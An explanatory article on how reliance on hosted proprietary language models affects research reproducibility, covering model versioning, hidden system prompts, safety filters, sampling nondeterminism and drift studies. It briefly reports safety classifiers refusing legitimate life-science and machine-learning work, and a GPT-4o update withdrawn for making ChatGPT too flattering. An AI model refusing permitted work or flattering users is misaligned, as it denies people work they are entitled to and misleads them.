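# Scientific dependence on proprietary AI and the reproducibility of research

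## How research uses hosted AI models and what can change beneath a study

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Researchers in many fields now use these models to sort documents, write analysis code and look for proofs, and some study the models themselves. Much of this work depends on hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. Users reach them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, and Anthropic's Claude is another. The provider owns the model and can change, restrict or withdraw it during a study or after the study is published.

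That dependence raises three questions. The first is reproducibility, or whether others can check a published result. The second is access equity, or how evenly the ability to use capable models is spread across researchers, institutions and countries. The third is epistemic independence, or whether scientists can still choose their questions, inspect their methods and judge their results without relying on a supplier's word or permission. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot, but it is a poor basis for a result that others must check. A model that researchers can download and keep may need computers that many of them do not have.

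### Three uses of a model

Some studies examine the model itself. A psychologist may ask whether conversations with a chatbot change people's opinions, and a linguist may ask whether a language model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The psychologist is studying the product people use, including any hidden instructions and filters, but these additions interfere with the linguist's study of the underlying model.

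In other studies, the model is an instrument that labels, scores or measures something else, such as the tone of newspaper articles or the symptoms in patients' notes. Readers of such a study may have no interest in the model itself, but its errors affect the result, just as a thermometer's errors affect a climate record.

Researchers can also use a model to produce results that people can check without it. A mathematician asks for a proof, or a programmer for a faster algorithm, and then tests the result. A correct proof stays valid after the provider has switched the model off. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the acceptable uses of models whose workings are secret, along with existence proofs, where one success shows that some system can do a task at all. This reasoning applies only to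 the result itself. If the mathematician also claims that the model finds such proofs nine times out of ten, the model becomes the object of study, and readers need it to check the figure.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is a hosted model whose weights the provider does not release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Michaelov and colleagues also require the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next token for any input. Even then, the training data may be secret. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose training data and training code are also public, as they are for Pythia and OLMo, two model families built for research.

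Open-weight models can also be hosted. Several companies run them on their own machines and charge by the request, so a laboratory does not have to buy the hardware. A researcher using such a service still depends on the host from day to day, but can move to another host or a university computer and keep using the same weights.

### Names, versions and retirement

A snapshot is one dated version of a hosted model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a general name, such as gpt-4o, which the provider can point to a new snapshot. Version pinning means calling a named snapshot instead of the alias. An alias can mislead because it may not point to the newest snapshot. OpenAI's catalogue entry for the model, *GPT-4o*, lists snapshots from May, August and November 2024, with the alias pointing to the one from August.

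Providers do change which model an alias points to. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI updated chat-latest, which points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users. But a name without a date is not always an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company changed its naming scheme with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed snapshot, while the older name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias.

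Drift is a change over time in how a hosted model behaves under the same name. It can come from a moving alias or from an update to the software around a fixed snapshot.

Providers also withdraw snapshots. Deprecation is the notice that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement (OpenAI calls it "shutdown") is when the provider stops serving it. Peer review alone can take longer than the minimum notice from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released Claude models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

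Once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer reproduce studies that ran on it, though they can still try to replicate them. Reproducing a study means rerunning it with its original data, code and model to see whether the same results come out. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility in the usual way for machine learning, as getting the same results from the same dataset and algorithm. Replicating a study means testing its claim again with new data, another model or another method.

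### From request to answer

Several layers of software and hardware process a user's request before returning an answer. Providers publish only some details of this setup, which differs between products, so any single description of the sequence is a simplification.

**Hidden system prompt.** A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's message. API users can write their own, but the provider may have added another. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API and getting the right one, which no model could know from training alone. Willison then supplied a system prompt asking for French. GPT-5 answered in French, still with the right date, so the user's system prompt had not replaced the provider's. Because the hidden prompt includes the date, the same request on two different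 days is no longer the same input. Users generally cannot read the hidden text in full or keep it from changing.

**Safety filter.** Many providers run classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request could help someone do harm. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and may delay an answer, return an error or cut off access. Anthropic's classifiers can decline a request and usually give a category, such as cyber harm, biological harm or help with building competing AI models. Legitimate work can also trigger them, including beneficial life-science research and benign machine learning, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. An API user can count the refusals but can't access the filter itself, which the provider can update at any time.

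**Routing.** The request next goes to a model, which may not be the one the user chose. In a fallback, the provider reroutes a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. Anthropic's API does this only if the user has asked for it, and the response names the model that answered. In the Claude app, automatic switching is on by default for Anthropic's Fable models, but users can turn it off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has also moved emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model, which angered paying users. A research team that does not save the model name with every response could have two models' answers in one dataset and no way to separate them.

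**Weights.** The model uses its weights to turn the text into a score for each possible next token. Version pinning is meant to keep these weights fixed. Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. With a closed model, users have to trust such a commitment because outsiders have no weights file to compare.

**Sampling settings.** The scores become probabilities, and the system draws a token from them. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

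p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose only two answers are possible, "hostile" with a score of 2 and "neutral" with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 the model returns "hostile" about 73% of the time. At *T* = 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time, and as *T* approaches zero the higher score always wins. A related setting, top_p, limits the draw to the likeliest tokens. A seed is a number meant to make the random draws repeatable.

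How much control users have over sampling settings depends on the provider and on whether they use an API or a website. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, includes temperature, top_p and seed, though not every model accepts every setting. La Malfa and colleagues found that the website versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked the temperature setting that the API offered. Anthropic removed temperature and top_p from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error.

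**Serving hardware.** Michaelov and colleagues note that the chips, software and numerical precision used to run a model can each affect its behaviour. Providers of closed models rarely disclose these details. OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that served the request. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, but some randomness remains that no setting removes. Users can tell from a new fingerprint that the configuration has changed, but they can't use it to restore the old one.

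**Post-processing.** Finally, the provider may filter, reformat or withhold the model's output. OpenAI's API marks an answer when a content filter has removed something from it. Providers do not document most other processing at this stage.

Pinning a snapshot therefore fixes only one of the seven layers. Anthropic acknowledges that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed, and describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. They may well be minor for most customers, but if a study measures how often a model refuses to answer, a new classifier could change that rate.

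### An example: labelling 10,000 news articles

Suppose a team wants to know whether newspaper coverage grew more hostile over ten years. It has a hosted model label 10,000 articles as hostile or not hostile, then calculates the trend from the labels. Papers vary in how precisely they identify the model, and this team's paper gives only "GPT-4o, 2025". A second team wants to reproduce the labels.

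A team trying to repeat the study cannot tell which model to call. The description fits all three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, and it also fits chatgpt-4o-latest. That API name pointed to the version then in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists no dated snapshot for it. The first team may also have used the ChatGPT website, which had its own hidden prompt and no temperature setting. If the first team called the alias gpt-4o, the August 2024 snapshot is only the best guess. The second team would also need to know details other than the model.

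| What the second team needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| The exact text of every article, including any cuts for length | The first team, if copyright allows |
| The full prompt, with its definition of "hostile" and any examples | The first team |
| The route (website or API) and the number of articles per request | The first team |
| The snapshot, and the model name returned with each answer | The first team, if it saved the responses |
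| Temperature, top_p, seed and the number of runs per article | The first team, if it used the API |
| The rule for turning answers into labels, including refusals and unclear answers | The first team |
| The date and system fingerprint of each request | The first team, if it saved them |
| The hidden prompt, filters, hardware and software in use on those dates | OpenAI only |
| A working copy of the snapshot | OpenAI only, until the shutdown |

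"GPT-4o, 2025" gives none of these details in full, and some of the gaps could change the trend itself. Without the definition, the second team does not know whether a neutral report of a hostile speech counts as hostile. Refusals are a less obvious problem. Articles about violence are probably more likely than articles about gardening to trigger a safety filter, and they may also be more hostile. If the first team dropped every article the model refused to label, it may have removed hostile coverage from its sample, and a later change in the filter would remove a different set.

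The last row of the table has a deadline. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its API on 17 February 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 snapshot. On 14 October, it announced that it would shut down the other two snapshots on 14 January 2027. Three months' notice is half OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. A second team that starts in December 2026 has a few weeks to make its requests, provided the first team used one of those two snapshots and recorded which one.

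Some checks remain possible after that date. If the first team has published its 10,000 labels, anyone can recompute the trend from them, which tests the statistics but not the labelling. The second team can also attempt a replication by having people read a sample of the articles or by labelling all of them with an open-weight model. If the trend appears again, the claim about newspapers gains support. If it does not, the first model may have mislabelled the articles or the new method may be worse, and the second team can no longer run the original model on new test articles to find out.

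## Theory: which conclusions need access to the model itself

The newspaper team could conclude from its 10,000 labels that coverage grew more hostile, or that GPT-4o is good at recognising hostility. The shutdown of GPT-4o weakens the second conclusion far more than the first. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues published a framework for distinguishing such cases. It covers research whose conclusions about a model should hold beyond the run that produced them, so it excludes studies that used a chatbot only to tidy their prose.

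### Three problems with closed models

Researchers seldom state their assumption that a model name refers to the same system today as it did last spring. The *versioning problem* is that this assumption can be wrong, because a provider may point the name to a newer version, update the model or retire it. Some chat products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two researchers may be testing different systems at the same time. A new version may behave very differently from the old one, as measurements of GPT-4 showed in 2023. Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could largely solve the problem by letting users pick an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving assurances that outsiders can trust. They knew of no provider that did so. Anthropic's fixed model names partly meet these conditions, but its retirement policy falls well short of lasting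 access.

The *credit assignment problem* is that users cannot tell which part of a product produced its behaviour. Besides a language model, the product may contain a hidden prompt, a search tool, a filter or a calculator, and a system with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the language model inside it. Suppose product A answers 90 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly and product B answers 80. If the language model contributed *m* points and everything around it contributed *w*, and the two simply added up, then

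(m_A − m_B) + (w_A − w_B) = 10

A user sees only the 10. A's model may be better, the two models may be equally good and only A has a calculator, or B's model may even be stronger. In real products the parts interact, so they are even harder to separate. A provider could remove the difficulty by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

The *information restriction problem* remains even if the product is stable and contains nothing but a language model. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but the user sees only the text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned something about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", though neither may be its first choice. Repeated requests are a poor way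 to check this, because if "leaves" has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a researcher needs about 100,000 requests on average to see it once, and "water" should be rarer. Asking the model which word makes more sense tests a different ability, answering questions about language, at which larger, more heavily trained models have an advantage.

Some APIs return probabilities for the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gave probabilities for words chosen by the researcher. They also knew of none that exposed its internal states, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its answer.

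### Six goals and their verdicts

The framework then takes six things a researcher might want from a model and asks whether each kind of access is enough.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: some system did this at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: what a model does with given inputs | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning | Yes |
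| Comparison: how two or more models differ | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability: explaining a model from its outputs | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model from its internal states | No | Sometimes, because the work may also need training data or code |

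An existence proof remains valid after the developer updates the model. For example, a saved conversation in which a chatbot misleads a user shows that this can happen, though not how often.

An evaluation usually is a claim about how often. Say a model labels 850 of 1,000 test articles correctly. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

so the team reports an accuracy of 85%, give or take about two points. That margin allows for luck in the choice of articles. It makes no allowance for a change in the model, and testing 100,000 articles instead of 1,000 would not help, because an update next week could move the true figure to 75%. A comparison has this weakness twice over, once for each model, and the credit assignment problem on top.

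Testing a claim about how a model produces its output requires access to its internals as well as a stable version. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model labels articles based on a handful of loaded words, regardless of the rest of the text. With the weights, the researcher can look for the internal signal that tracks those words, suppress it and see whether the label changes. With a closed model, the researcher can only edit the article and watch the output, and any change could come from a hidden prompt or filter. A claim that the model learned this pattern from newspaper archives would also require examining the training data.

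Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that a study using an open-weight model can still be unsound. The test questions may have been in the training data, which researchers can check only if the model is fully open, and the model may still be a bad measure of hostility. They propose a checklist on which authors state whether any main result depends on a model's behaviour generalising. If one does, authors also state whether the system is identifiable, stable and available to others, and whether they have enough information about it to support their claim. Reviewers could reject papers that use closed models without justifying the inferences.

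### How the argument developed

It began with a narrower complaint about baselines, the existing systems against which researchers compare new methods. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, many papers in natural language processing used it as a baseline. Anna Rogers, a researcher in the field, proposed that only open and reasonably reproducible systems should count as required baselines. The post that Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* went further, arguing that science cannot meaningfully study closed models. The 2026 framework does not support that claim, since two of its six verdicts on closed models are an unqualified yes.

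The rule about baselines has lasted better. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, now tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim. Its guidelines also criticise the assumption that scientific questions can be asked only of the "best" models. The association's publication ethics policy encourages, but does not require, authors who need language models for their research to use open, ethically sourced ones.

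Around the same time as Rogers, the political scientist Arthur Spirling called on researchers to build open models themselves. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarises his proposal, which used BLOOM as its example. The company Hugging Face built BLOOM with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some French government money. Spirling admitted that such projects have less funding than commercial ones and that models go out of date within weeks or months. Using open-weight models from companies such as Meta is easier, but he noted that researchers who do so can keep the copies they download while still depending on the company's goodwill for the next model.

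La Malfa and colleagues extended the complaint in 2024 to the whole practice of selling language models as a service. They noted that once a provider withdraws a model, confidence in a test of it rests on the recorded data and on what other researchers think of the testing method. They also described "user contamination", in which a researcher sends new test questions to a hosted model and the provider trains the next version on them. The next version may then score higher because it has seen the questions. If so, the first test has made the questions unreliable for later researchers, and better record-keeping by the researcher would not fix that.

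By 2026 the argument had reached psychology. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are quickly changing the field's research methods and that relying on proprietary ones puts transparency and reproducibility at risk. It recommends giving priority to open models and standardising what authors report. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), a consensus document, already provides a reporting standard. Its 81 authors include Spirling, as well as McLoughlin and Crockett, two of the four people who wrote the psychology paper.

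The first remedy does more, because reporting cannot bring back a retired model. But if a paper gives the model's version and the date, readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

### The case for using closed models

Closed models are worth studying simply because many people use them, as in the psychologist's study of chatbots and opinions. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and their checklist allows such a study to use a system that nobody can replicate exactly, provided the researchers justify the choice. Closed models are also worth studying in research on harm, where a single documented case can matter immediately. The European Open Source AI Index is right that nobody can understand AI as a whole by looking only at proprietary models, which is a reason to study open models as well as closed ones.

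A second defence is that science does not depend on rerunning the original test. If one chatbot shifted people's opinions in 2024 and three unrelated chatbots do so in 2026, the new results support the general claim better than a perfect rerun of the first experiment would. But a rerun can help find mistakes. Three successes with other chatbots would not reveal that the 2024 team had miscoded its data or thrown out inconvenient conversations. Saved transcripts would help with that, without access to the model. So this defence works well for claims about people or newspapers and much less well for claims about the 2024 chatbot.

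An open-weight model's labels can be reproducible and still wrong. If the model mislabels a third of the articles, anyone who reruns it will get the same errors. Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose a closed model over an open one on reported performance alone, because the reported comparison is unreliable. This is a good argument against trusting a provider's published scores. It is weaker against a team that has tried both models on a few hundred of its own hand-labelled articles and found that the closed one makes fewer mistakes. That test gives the team evidence about the labels it is about to use, even if it can't show how the model will perform next year.

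Closed models are also cheaper and more convenient than running a large model locally, which takes hardware and skill. But companies now host open-weight models, which removes much of that burden, and two research facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart eDIF, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

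Providers also have a good reason for withdrawing models. La Malfa and colleagues point out that newer versions close security holes, so attackers can go on exploiting an old model that is kept running for science. They suggest limiting access to vetted people and organisations, though this would mean fewer independent checks.

### A theorem and a hostility score

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how little some results depend on the model that produced them. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. Let *d* be the polynomial's degree and *v* the variance of its value across all inputs. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture was that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v/d*, however many variables there are.

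This matters for quantum computing because, after a quantum computer has queried its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the conjecture holds, the number of queries this takes grows only as a power of *T*, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer queries than an ordinary one.

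On 6 November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's in-house research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and because human experts had gone through the argument and understood it. Four of those experts had already written their own exposition.

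Neither check involves Anthropic's model or requires the company's help. Anyone can download the files and run Lean on them. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement in the files, so a mathematician has to confirm that this statement is the conjecture.

Outsiders cannot rerun the search because they have no access to the model. Aaronson also did not know how much of the work to credit to PSI's system and how much to the model inside it, which is another case of the credit assignment problem. A claim that the system can settle problems of this difficulty in three days would need support from repeated runs.

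A second model can also prove the same theorem without access to the first. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture about how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent using only additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds for the amount of computation. Both are large enough to settle the conjecture.

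A proof can, however, be checked before anyone understands it. The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even good approximate answers are hard to find. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together some of its claims. Mathematicians could trust the result without relying on OpenAI's word, but at least one expert needed a hosted model to learn from it in those first hours.

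No tool can check a hostility score the way Lean checks a proof. If GPT-4o gives an article 7 out of 10, readers may think it deserves a 4, but their disagreement does not show that the model made a mistake. The score depends on the weights, the prompt and whatever else the provider had in place that day. After the provider shuts the model down, nobody can find out whether the same article would usually have scored 7, whether a slightly different prompt would have produced a 4, or whether the model gives higher scores to articles about certain politicians.

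### What the framework proves

Michaelov and colleagues sometimes imply more than their verdicts support. In answer to the point about cost, they say that if no inference from such work is reliable, it is unclear what anyone learns from it. That holds for conclusions about a model's continuing behaviour. But a dated evaluation with saved outputs still records what a product was giving its users that month, which may be all that a study of the product's social effects needs.

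Most of the restrictions also depend on how companies currently run their services. If a provider kept old snapshots available, offered the bare model and returned full probabilities, the three verdicts of "only in principle" would become close to yes. Only the verdict on mechanistic work follows from the definition of a closed model, because outsiders cannot study internal states they never receive.

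The framework therefore rules out some inferences from closed models but not others. It is weakest on the use of a model as a measuring instrument, which is not one of its six goals but is how the newspaper study uses GPT-4o. The nearest guidance is the checklist's question about whether a main result depends on the model's behaviour generalising. For the newspaper study, the answer depends on what else the team did. If several people rated a random sample of the articles from each year, and the team published those ratings with the model's labels, readers could estimate how often the model was wrong and whether its errors grew over the decade, without running it again. If the team has only the model's labels, its conclusion about newspapers depends on an unstated assumption that GPT-4o labels hostility accurately, and equally accurately for old and new articles. That assumption is an evaluation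 of a closed model, so the versioning problem applies to it in full.

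## Experiments and repeated measurements of hosted models

If the newspaper team sent its 10,000 articles to GPT-4o a second time, some of the labels would probably change. They can change within minutes because of how the provider runs the model, or over months because the provider has updated it. Switching to another model would also change the labels. Researchers have measured all three effects by repeating identical requests, comparing versions of the same service from different months, and swapping one model for another.

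### The same request, repeated

Hosted models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. At that setting, the system always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, so the answer should always be the same.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and they round after every operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

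(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 10^20 that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

Language models rarely handle numbers that large, but they commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps very few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

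A model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into pieces, work on the pieces in parallel and then combine the results. The software chooses whichever split is fastest for the amount of work, which depends on other users because providers process several requests together in a batch. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a server may regroup requests while it is still generating an answer. In most models, the number of other requests can change the order in which the numbers are added, but the content of those requests makes no difference. Some models, however, send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and according to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of expert can depend on what else is in the batch.

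These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different tokens, the model is continuing a different text in each. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because it repeats the random draws but not the probabilities they are applied to.

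The company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of the variation in September 2025, and wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS, which works on the model-serving program SGLang, built on these routines and tested the result on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials of each test produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, depending on the test, and exactly one in deterministic mode. Since the new routines removed the variation, the order of the sums must have been causing it, at least in this set-up.

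Making output repeatable slows the model down. SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, compared with a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines' own version. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower routines and total output fell by 56%. Their alternative generates text normally, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that differs, so the extra work is mainly limited to the requests that need it.

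Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can already make the models' answers repeatable. The serving program vLLM has a single setting for this, described in its *Batch Invariance* documentation. Michaelov and colleagues note that users of closed models have no such setting.

A fixed batch size would not remove every difference, because different types of GPU also add numbers in different orders (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). The paper presents routines that gave identical results for a model's main matrix calculations on three types of Nvidia GPU.

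They also found that some differences between GPUs came only from the date. The standard template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt, so tests that ran past midnight no longer used the same input. This alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between GPUs when they would otherwise have matched. *Dating the Model* (2026) also found that outputs were identical across runs once the date was held constant. GPT-5 users can't hold the date constant because it is in the hidden prompt.

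### How much the repeats differ

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five hosted models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each test ten times with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tests, accuracy differed by 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When the researchers ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the answers were always the same. This suggests that the variation came from how the models were served, but the researchers could not inspect the providers' systems to confirm this.

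The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. On questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its wording was identical for only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for 50% of questions, and its wording varied on every question. Longer answers were less stable, as expected if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. The newspaper team would therefore do better to ask for a one-word label than for a paragraph of reasoning followed by a label, provided the short answers are as accurate.

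The temperature setting can strongly affect how much a model's output varies between runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a distinct output.

Some studies found that the substance of the answers changed between runs, not only the wording. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked models to name the faulty lines in each Java program 13 times at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 mini named different lines across runs for 42% of the programs in one collection and 71% in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 65% and 82%.

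Averages over many items can be steady across repeated runs. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a 1,540-question test of GPT-4o mini six times, and the best and worst scores differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, and all three runs had success rates close to 96%.

A calculation for the newspaper study shows why. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 articles are so borderline that each could go either way with equal chance, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the number labelled hostile is then

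√(300 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.7 articles

which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A second team would not get identical labels, but it would get almost the same trend. The calculation is too optimistic if a change of hardware pushes many borderline articles in the same direction.

Scores vary much more on small tests. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was about 1 point. When the team did the calculations in 32-bit precision (FP32), the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to 0.12 points on the larger set.

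A published claim that one model beats another by two points on a hundred questions is therefore weak if each model was run only once, even if both are still available. Many test suites nevertheless assume that greedy decoding gives a unique answer, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to use fixed seeds, record system fingerprints and archive the raw outputs rather than rely on temperature zero alone.

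### The same name, months apart

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison over time, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could be compared directly because OpenAI was offering both snapshots of each model at the time. The results show what someone who specified only a general name, such as "GPT-4", could have experienced between spring and summer.

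In the most widely discussed test, the models had to determine whether a number was prime, reasoning step by step. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this test could not measure the ability to recognise primes. If every number in a test is prime, a model that always answers yes scores 100% and one that always answers no scores 0%, though neither can identify primes. A change from always answering yes to always answering no would therefore look like a collapse in mathematical skill.

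The revised paper added 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). On this balanced set, a model that always answers "prime" or always answers "composite" scores 50%. Chen and colleagues also compared prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that asked only for an answer.

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
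| GPT-4, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The objection holds for the June version of GPT-4. It called nearly 99% of the numbers composite and recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, which is the 2.4% reported in the first version of the paper. But the March version scored 84%, which it could not have done by giving the same answer almost every time. GPT-4 had therefore lost some ability to tell primes from composites, though far less than the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% suggested.

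The "answer only" rows help to show what changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 32.9 points between March and June when the prompt asked for reasoning, but by 8.6 points when it didn't. When asked for reasoning, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, typically working through possible divisors. The June version averaged 3.9 characters, barely enough for a yes or no in brackets. So most of the fall came from a change in behaviour, as GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction to show its steps. The results don't show whether a different prompt would have brought the reasoning back.

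The distinction also applies to the paper's programming test, which counted an answer as correct only if the code ran exactly as the model returned it. Correct code with extra formatting around it would fail. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June, so lower scores on this test do not show that they had become worse at programming.

GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts, but it answered opinion surveys less often. The drop in answers could ruin a study that used the model in place of survey respondents, even if the model's abilities had not changed.

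The claim that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics depends on whether the model had lost an ability or only changed how it tended to respond. In either case, an automated analysis that relied on the March behaviour would produce different numbers. Even a correct description of the March version was out of date within three months.

The experiment covers two models over one interval, so it cannot show how often hosted models drift or how many published results drift has affected. Michaelov and colleagues add that OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, which rules out a full rerun. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still recheck the scoring.

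### Detecting silent changes and substituted models

Providers have since acknowledged changes that users could not have detected from the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that three infrastructure bugs had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Pinning a snapshot would not have protected a study from these bugs, because they were in the system that runs the model.

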